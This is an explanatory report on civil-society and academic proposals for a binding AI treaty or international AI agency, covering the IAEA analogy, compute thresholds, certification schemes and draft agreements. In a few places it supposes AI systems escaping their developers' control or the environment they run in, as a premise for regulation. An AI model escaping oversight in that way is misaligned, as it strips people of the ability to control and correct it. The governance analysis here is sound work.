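# Proposals from civil society and academics for a binding AI treaty or an international AI agency

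## Background: the 2023 call for an "IAEA for superintelligence" and the rules that already exist

Since 2023, AI company leaders, campaigners, think tanks and academics have proposed binding international rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) or an international body to oversee its development. One of the best-known proposals is *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published on 22 May 2023, when they led OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The post was about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

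They put forward three ideas. The first was coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The proposal included no figure for that rate and no way to measure it. The second idea was an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely developers deploy their systems, and set the level of security they must maintain. The third idea was technical research on how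 to make a superintelligence safe, which they called an open question.

They expected to need the agency "eventually". Before then, companies could voluntarily adopt elements of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then implement them. They wanted the agency to focus on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and to let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say. They judged the risks of the systems of 2023 to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

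The 2023 call did not propose stopping superintelligence altogether. It predicted great benefits and argued that a halt would be very hard to enforce, because the cost of building superintelligence was falling and the number of developers was growing. It said a halt would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. The call's second idea, an agency that has to find every effort above a threshold, faces a similar problem. It needs much the same monitoring as a ban above that threshold, and falling costs make both harder. The call's partial answer was that tracking computing power and energy use could help a lot, but supporters of a ban could give the same answer.

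The steps in the post differ in legal force. Voluntary commitments by companies are soft law, as are declarations, codes and standards. Soft law guides states or companies without legally binding them. One example is the 2023 code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process. A treaty, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law once they have joined it. The IAEA was created by a treaty, its Statute. An AI agency with a right to enter data centres would almost certainly need a treaty too, since states have no general duty to admit foreign inspectors.

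### How the IAEA came about and what it does

The first attempts at international control of nuclear energy failed. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) dates them to 1946–1948. The most formal was the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations. Under the plan, nations would have handed the technology over to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, reports several explanations for the plan's collapse: Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy, and a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance.

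President Eisenhower's proposal, made in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, was more modest. According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 nations unanimously approved the agency's Statute in October 1956, and the agency was founded in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help did not serve any military purpose. Its first safeguards, the checks against military use, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

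The wider role came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliged states without nuclear weapons to place all their fissile material under IAEA safeguards, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* recounts. These states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty sets out these promises, and the IAEA verifies that the parties keep them.

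The method relies mainly on accounting, in which a state reports what nuclear material it holds and the agency tracks the quantities. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the rest of the system: seals, cameras and tamper-evident devices to monitor the material, routine inspections and, where necessary, special inspections. If the agency finds a state in breach, its Board of Governors can refer the case to the UN Security Council. States then decide on sanctions and export controls.

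The IAEA's record is mixed. Its safeguards work best on material that a state has declared. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of Iraq's covert nuclear programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 with limited consequences, and that a permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to protect itself or an ally.

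### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, and people fear catastrophe from both. The most practical similarity is that each depends on a physical input that inspectors might count. For AI, that input is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives the example of EU law, which classes a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips running without pause would take less than twelve days.

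Training on that scale takes large halls of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have something to look for. More training compute also tends to bring more capability, which is why most proposals use a compute threshold as a first filter for dangerous models. Brundage, whom the OpenAI authors had thanked in their post, writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that a key ingredient of any such agency is access to the chip supply chain, which would help it learn where the biggest data centres are. But Brundage expects that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI.

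The analogy with nuclear material weakens once training is over, because a trained model is a file that can be stolen by copying, without leaving the gap in the accounts that stolen uranium would. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that companies have commercial reasons to spread their models widely, and that high-end chips may not remain the bottleneck. Inspectors can also learn a good deal about whether uranium could be used in a bomb by measuring its quantity and enrichment, but a FLOP count shows only how large a training run was, not what the model can do or how it will behave. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the analogy breaks down here, between physical and cognitive verification, and that unless this problem is solved, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it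 work.

The duty to accept full nuclear safeguards falls on states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the leading countries, because the developers above the threshold are there. Those countries have the most to hide and the most power to refuse. The agency would also go further than the IAEA, which does not license reactors or decide which of them may run. OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" called for an authority that could restrict deployment. Finally, the key states broadly agreed on the scale of the nuclear danger in 1957, but they do not agree on the danger from frontier AI today.

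Within weeks of the OpenAI post, Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejected the model because AI differs from nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that the IAEA's own safeguards started small and grew, and that 178 states now belong to the agency. That is a fair answer to the complaint that an AI agency could not do everything at once. It helps less with the problem of what to measure, since the IAEA knew from the beginning which material it had to count. The nuclear precedent therefore seems more useful for tracking hardware than for judging models.

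### Why international rules

National law could do part of this, and the second step in the OpenAI post relies on it. Scholefield and colleagues collect three reasons researchers also want agreements between states.

One reason is that harm crosses borders. If a model trained in one country helps someone build a biological weapon, or escapes its developer's control, strict rules in a neighboring country offer little protection. Another is competition. A state that slows its own developers to make AI safer may lose ground to a rival that does not, so each has a reason to neglect safety even if both would prefer a slower race. Hatz describes a formal model of such races by Stafford and others, in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous and spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging earlier deployment of immature systems. The last reason is that the supply chain for AI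 chips is global, so no government can see all of it alone, and checking where the chips have gone takes cooperation.

These reasons do not all support the same remedy. An agreement among the few countries that make the chips and the machines for producing them could address the supply-chain argument. The argument from competition requires the main rivals to join, but the rivalry that weakens national safety rules may also keep them out, and the same kind of rivalry defeated the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports one reading in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other states from getting the bomb.

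### The binding law of late 2026

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), negotiations began in spring 2022 and included the EU and observer states from outside Europe, with the European Commission and the United States dominating. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It is a framework convention, which sets aims, principles and a decision process and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, each a further agreement on one issue. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces this choice to a 2020 feasibility study, which argued that detailed duties would be premature, that states would join a looser text more readily, and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation.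 Stoyanova compares the published drafts and finds that the negotiators then weakened the protections, partly by regulating private companies only indirectly.

The final text of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) commits each party to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties apply directly to public authorities. Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from private companies, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, calls this an opt-in, which slightly overstates the parties' freedom, because they cannot ignore companies altogether. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

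The exclusions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It also generally does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers train frontier models at this stage, which is also when the agency the OpenAI authors proposed would have most to inspect. Parties have to consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban, but each decides for itself. They report to a conference of the parties and set up their own domestic oversight bodies, but the convention does not provide for international inspectors.

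The convention is also not yet in force, because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, on 15 May 2026 by the EU, which is not a Council member. China, India and Russia took no part in the negotiations, and Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under the Trump administration.

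The EU AI Act has more force. It is EU law, not an agreement that any country can join, but it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that this access can extend to source code and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. These powers took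 effect on schedule, but amendments to the Act delayed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

In Europe, the first two steps of the OpenAI sequence have roughly happened. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, and a public authority can now examine their models. The Act also addresses part of the argument from competition, since it applies to American companies that want European customers, even if they stay in America.

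However, the Act relies on control of market access, so it is weakest against a developer that keeps a model for internal use or sells it only elsewhere. Crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold triggers duties, but the Act does not cap training compute. Neither the Act nor the convention limits how fast capabilities may grow, creates a joint laboratory, or gives an international body the authority to halt a dangerous training run. They also don't give the United States and China a way to check what the other is building.

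## What an international body would do, and in what legal form

The OpenAI leaders imagined one authority that would inspect, audit and restrict. Within two months of their post, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight things that international bodies could do about AI and asked what kinds of institution might do them. The group included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics. They compared options without calling for an immediate treaty or claiming that their grouping of the functions was the best one.

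Four of the functions concern science and technology: safety research, building expert consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models. Monitoring and input control constrain states the most, because they limit what a government can keep secret or buy. States that cannot agree on either could still fund research jointly.

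### Four model institutions

A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to assess what advanced AI can do and what dangers it brings, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Ho and colleagues worried that there was too little research to assess and that governments might politicise the work. The IPCC report they cite was written by 234 scientists and drew on 14,000 papers, and the study of advanced AI's risks had nothing comparable in 2023. They suggested that a smaller and less official panel might respond faster. The commission is the model that has come closest to existing, since the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025.

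An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write international safety standards, help countries put them into practice and perhaps check that they comply. Its precedents are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IAEA, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The organisation might not keep up with AI development, because international standards usually take a long time to agree, while a model that counted as frontier a year ago may already be outdated and widely available. It would have to keep revising which systems it supervises. It would also have to give states a reason to join.

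A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and spread access to it, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, funds innovation and negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. Ho and colleagues doubt that access is the main obstacle, because a country also needs infrastructure, trained people and local businesses before it can make much use of a model. More speculatively, they suggest that the Collaborative could offer safe models to states that accept limits on their own AI development. But a system able to defend a country against dangerous AI would probably be a very capable general-purpose model, and so dangerous itself if it leaked.

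The last institutional model, an AI Safety Project, follows CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers a large supply of computing power and access to companies' AI models so they could work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Companies might refuse access, since a researcher with enough of it could copy a model or learn how to build it. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them. Ho and colleagues suggest graded access to address the first problem and joint appointments to address the second. Researchers can test for dangerous abilities through an ordinary interface, but they need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to study its inner workings. An older, less sensitive model may be enough for that kind of study.

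Three of these bodies could start with money and willing participants. Only the Governance Organization resembles the agency in the OpenAI post, but Ho and colleagues treat monitoring as something it might do for a future agreement.

### How intrusive the monitoring would be

Ho and colleagues place monitoring methods on a scale of intrusiveness. At the lightest end, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. For AI, this could mean registering large training runs. A more intrusive method is to review national regulators. ICAO and FATF examine whether a country has adopted the right rules, and sometimes whether it enforces them, but national authorities still supervise the airlines and banks. Under the most intrusive method, an international body would look for large data centres and send inspectors into them, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear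 sites.

Agreement gets harder along this scale because the information needed to reassure a rival can also be useful to it. A government that suspects another of cheating learns little from the other's self-reports. An inspector inside the data centre could tell it much more, but might also find out how the model works. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) mentions a belief that some states used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. As a warning, Ho and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, where negotiators had great difficulty with verification, and the Biological Weapons Convention, where they failed to agree on it. Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring could one day check a training run without exposing its secrets.

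### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager and colleagues proposed a full scheme based on reviewing national regulators. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify whole jurisdictions and leave national authorities to regulate companies.

1. The IAIO agrees minimum standards with national regulators, drawing on expertise from companies and academics.
2. Each state writes the standards into law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it licenses frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
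3. The IAIO audits the state, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies it if it passes.
4. Certified states refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and may also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

A small country without the means to run a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, and would impose any penalties itself.

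The model is aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies, so a country that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets has to comply.

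As evidence that such arrangements work, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also improved enormously in that time, so ICAO was responsible for only part of the decline. Their figures for FATF are more direct evidence of whether countries adopt standards. In 2022, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. They concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell as a result.

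Trade sanctions usually suffer from free riding, because each state would prefer others to bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that certification could depend on a state having the trade restrictions in its law. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. If one major market left, however, others might follow, and the scheme might collapse.

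Ho and colleagues list similar inducements, including access to the Collaborative's AI and to computing power, which a few countries control. Some evidence supports tying agreements to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended effects.

These inducements should work best on countries that need foreign chips, models or customers. They give less leverage over the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips and build many of the leading models, and China, which has a huge domestic market and is already subject to American chip export controls. Other countries would have strong reasons to join if both did, but if either stayed out, certified states would have to decide whether they could do without its products.

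Border enforcement would also be harder than in aviation. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but a customs officer cannot easily tell which model helped to design a product. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their scheme also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes, so a government could exempt a dangerous project by running it itself.

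Trager and colleagues think the International AI Organization (IAIO) would not need a treaty, because national trade laws would give its decisions force. It could be a UN agency, a public-private partnership or an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names and was set up without a treaty. Doing without a treaty would save time, but the International Civil Aviation Organization, a model for the IAIO, rests on one, the Chicago Convention of 1944. A private body might also struggle to tell a country as powerful as the United States or China that it had failed an audit.

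### A framework convention with four tiers of risk

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes starting with a treaty. This would be a framework convention with a wider remit than the Council of Europe's, and protocols would add the details.

They sketch nine possible protocols. Three would spread the benefits of AI, through access to safe tools, public goods such as vaccines, and a fairer distribution of the income AI generates. Four would address risks: catastrophic threats to public safety, concentration of power, exceptionally persuasive AI, and military use. The other two would provide for legitimate decisions about future AI and for a worldwide discussion of questions such as what to do if AI became sentient.

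Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a protocol on public safety to come early, partly because states that disagree about sharing income still have a common interest in avoiding catastrophe. Parties would promise not to allow, anywhere under their effective control, an AI system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety. The protocol could sort systems into four tiers.

| Assessed risk to global public safety | Who could develop the system |
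|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, subject to whatever rules each country chooses |
| Manageable | Licensed developers, under common global standards |
| Tolerable | An international joint laboratory only |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until adequate safety and control methods exist |

Five bodies would run this system. A council would make the political decisions, including where to draw the lines between tiers. A scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of AI system. An agency would write licensing standards, accredit national regulators and monitor states. A laboratory would operate the only facility allowed to train AI systems too risky to license. An adjudicator would settle disputes.

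Suppose a company plans a series of AI assistants for biologists. The first one summarises research papers. The commission rates this type of system as a negligible risk, so the company needs no licence under the protocol.

The second assistant can plan experiments and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, which might give some help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The commission rates the risk as manageable, and the agency's standards now apply. A national regulator accredited by the agency grants a licence after outside experts have tested the model and the company has shown it can protect the weights from theft. If the country has no such regulator, the agency can handle the licensing itself.

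The company then proposes an assistant that could design new pathogens and run long projects with little supervision, but that might also greatly speed up vaccine research. When the commission's estimates vary, as they do here, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want decisions to follow the most cautious ones within a reasonable range. These put the system above the limit for a licence, so the company is not allowed to train it. The agency can recommend that the laboratory train it instead, and the council decides whether the benefits justify this.

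Finally, the company designs a system so capable that nobody knows how to keep it under control. The commission rates the risk as unacceptable, so even the laboratory may not build it. The ban lasts until safety methods improve enough for the commission to lower its rating. If the company's government lets the company build the system anyway, the agency reports the breach and recommends a response. If the government disputes the finding, the adjudicator hears the case and recommends penalties. The council then decides on sanctions, which the member states would have to carry out.

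One advantage of this design is that states would not need to agree in advance on how dangerous AI will become. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe one future in which progress is slow and control methods improve, so national regulators handle most systems and the laboratory has little to do. In another, capabilities advance quickly without reliable control, many systems move to the laboratory, and the laboratory itself does not pursue the most powerful ones.

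The plan depends on the commission's ratings. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest learning from industries such as nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of known components. Nobody has a comparable method for an AI system that does not exist yet, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that methods for assessing AI risk are at an early stage. A very cautious commission might send every new frontier model to the laboratory, while a council under commercial pressure might set the thresholds so that none went there.

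The laboratory is meant to take the riskiest systems out of competition between companies and countries. It would also hold the most powerful AI in the world, so states would probably fight hard over control of the council. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to persuade states to join or how to verify that they comply.

### Vague promises and a hybrid treaty

Protocols to a framework convention can take a very long time to enter into force. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, notes that the UN climate convention had been in force for eleven years before the Kyoto Protocol took effect, and for 22 years before the Paris Agreement did. The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the encouraging exception, having taken effect only four months after its parent convention. Some states may also treat the parent convention's vague duties as all they have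 to do, or ratify it and then refuse to join the protocols.

Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention to a set of separate, narrow treaties. They fear that the United States and its allies would write a treaty on model safety that was loose enough to protect their lead, while China led countries that felt excluded into a different one. A detailed treaty written in a hurry might also stay in place for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

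To avoid vagueness, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid convention. It would cover most international AI issues, set specific duties and create working institutions where states already agree, and leave disputed matters to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this, with detailed rules on transport and a later protocol on liability. For AI, Villalobos and Maas want some prohibitions in the main treaty and an institution able to verify compliance from the beginning. They say that if states refuse, the treaty should at least set up a basic system that the conference of the parties can strengthen without a new protocol. They also want the treaty to list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and to make access to markets or to the benefits of AI depend on compliance.

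This answers the complaint about form well, since a framework convention need not be empty. It is less convincing about how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in which all members endorsed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but governments can endorse those words without accepting any particular ban. One of their suggested red lines would cover highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, so such a ban would meet strong commercial opposition. States obliged by a deadline to negotiate a protocol may also fail to agree on one.

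### Designs since 2025

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (published online in 2025), Belfield combines several of these ideas in the most detailed later design, an International AI Agency that would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new models and then share their methods, which governments would turn into common safeguards at AI summits. The agency would then check compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with what independent testers find. Eventually, inspectors would try out audits of data centres. The agency would monitor companies and their facilities as well as regulators, though Belfield sees this difference from the IAIO as a matter of degree.

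A separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of advanced chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models in a joint project. Such a project should be easier to set up than CIGI's international laboratory, but it would exclude China, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the plan's last phase. The plan also built on American rules that no longer exist, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025.

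The proposal *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) draws on the IAEA's inspections and technical assistance, the UN climate convention, and the World Health Organization's binding rules on reporting epidemics. An AI version of those health rules would presumably require governments to tell one another about serious incidents.

The division that Villalobos and Maas feared has become more likely. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) places in a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. Hatz reports that many researchers reject copying any one existing body, and that AI governance may develop into a patchwork of this kind. A patchwork can share out research, standards and aid quite well, but it is poorly suited to a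 ban because a developer could move to a country that had not joined the relevant agreement.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the plans of Ho and colleagues, Belfield and others all depend on technical mechanisms "that do not yet exist at governance grade", such as reliable metering of computation on the chip itself. This criticism applies to CIGI's upper two tiers, where the agency would have to detect a forbidden training run in a country that wanted to hide it. But a scientific commission or a shared research laboratory would not need these mechanisms, and auditors could review national regulators with documents and interviews.

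## What would be forbidden, and how compliance would be checked

An international body needs rules to enforce, and the most common proposal is a compute threshold. An early public call for one came in an open letter at aitreaty.org, which its organisers announced on 30 October 2023, two days before the first global AI safety summit opened in the UK. According to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student, led the effort. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, Yi Zeng, a Chinese expert on AI governance who had briefed the UN Security Council, and Luke Muehlhauser, a board member of the AI company Anthropic. They wanted the summit to set up a working group to draft a treaty with four components:

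- Global compute thresholds, which governments would lower over time as algorithms improved.
- A "CERN for AI Safety", a joint laboratory for safety research and the safe development of AI.
- Access to safe models through an online interface, so that countries had less reason to race.
- A commission to monitor compliance, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

The letter presented the thresholds as limits on how much compute anyone could use to train a model, but gave no figures. In his accompanying statement, Bengio asked for a looser rule, under which companies building systems above some level would have to be "demonstrably safe". Bilge's own draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, is stricter and sets two exact thresholds. Only a joint laboratory could train a model above the lower threshold, and nobody could train one above the higher threshold.

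### "A Narrow Path"

Bilge later co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Andrea Miotti, Dave Kasten and James Newport. Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* sets out three phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass laws to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions, so that neither rogue developers nor rivalry between states could undermine those laws. In Phase 2, scientists would learn to measure and predict machine intelligence, and then build very powerful AI that people could control.

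Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Miotti said that with a fixed number, planners have to check whether their measures, taken together, would hold for that long. Twenty years also allows for how slowly governments build institutions. The plan assumed that superintelligence might arrive in three to 15 years, so the laws would have to last more than 15 years.

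Phase 0 would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can escape the environment they run in. Developers would have to keep their models within predictable bounds and get a licence for models above a certain size. Independent national regulators could stop a training run, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut a model down.

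Most of these rules concern what a system can do, so they could cover a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but they are also harder to define. When the plan appeared online, one reader objected that the ban on AI improving AI would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. One of the plan's authors replied that it covered only "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write. The reader responded that this still includes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. That seems right. The definition excludes ordinary software, but AI already writes much of the code at leading AI companies, and a strict reading of the ban would end that practice.

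The institutions of Phase 1 would include an international oversight system and GUARD, a joint project on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. In a later policy brief for national governments, ControlAI kept the licences but proposed using benchmarks of general intelligence, as well as compute thresholds, to decide when a licence is required.

### Thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP

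Scholefield and colleagues collected the figures in earlier proposals. Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed the lowest figure, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and PauseAI, a campaign group, proposed the highest trigger for oversight.

| Proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | Nobody may train the model |
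| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Only a joint laboratory may train it |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | The developer needs a licence |
| Miotti and Wasil's separate policy paper | 10²⁴ | Only a multinational consortium may train it |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | The developer needs approval, which depends on tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Bilge's treaty | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Nobody may train the model |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is 4,000 times the cap Miotti and Wasil proposed. It is below PauseAI's compute threshold, but PauseAI's proposal would also cover models that it expected to surpass GPT-4. Trager and colleagues would have let a licensed company train R1, while Bilge would have allowed only the joint laboratory to do so.

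The consortium in the table is MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.) Miotti and Wasil left it out of their treaty text, and a reader's comment on *International treaty for global compute caps* welcomed the omission. The reader argued for a cap on the grounds that nobody, including an international organisation or OpenAI, knows how to build AGI safely. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt a joint laboratory either. An exemption makes sense if haste is the main danger, since a joint laboratory could remove the pressure to race, but it makes much less sense if developers still wouldn't know how to build AGI safely without a race.

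Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty with no fixed ceiling on compute. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, would set and revise a compute threshold. They would periodically examine any model above the threshold during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. Ideally the treaty would cover both military and civilian models. To be effective, it would need both the United States and China to join.

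This depends heavily on tests that are still immature. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails at a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but that success does not necessarily make it dangerous, since answering questions about biology, for example, is different from helping a beginner make a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would convince policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove safety, though they concede that nobody can yet show how a system reaches its conclusions.

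The conditional treaty does not fully settle whether developers must prove safety or the institutes must prove danger. In one sentence the institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable, and in the next a pause follows if they determine that it is not. The treaty could amount to a ban if developers had to prove safety with today's methods, but the institutes might rarely order a pause if they had to prove danger.

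### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed recent design avoids that judgement by banning large training runs outright. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries, and either of those two could veto the decisions of its technical body.

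The draft sets these limits on training:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government reports the run in advance and gives the technical body supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of a model after its initial run. This limit also covers all new training of models that existed before the agreement.

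A second set of rules covers chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform 990 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no individual owns that many. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if a fast enough network connects them or if they work on the same task.

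The third set restricts research, because better algorithms can make AI more capable without more compute. *Article VIII* of a closely related treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website lists four kinds: better methods for creating frontier models, training spread across many sites or suited to consumer hardware, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would exempt safe AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars.

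The ban on research is also the hardest part to check. Inspectors can look for a large data centre, but a few people working on a new idea leave much less evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors could also check indirectly, because training runs above 10²² FLOP would be allowed to use only techniques on an approved list, and an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. None of these methods would reliably reveal work that never reached a monitored computer.

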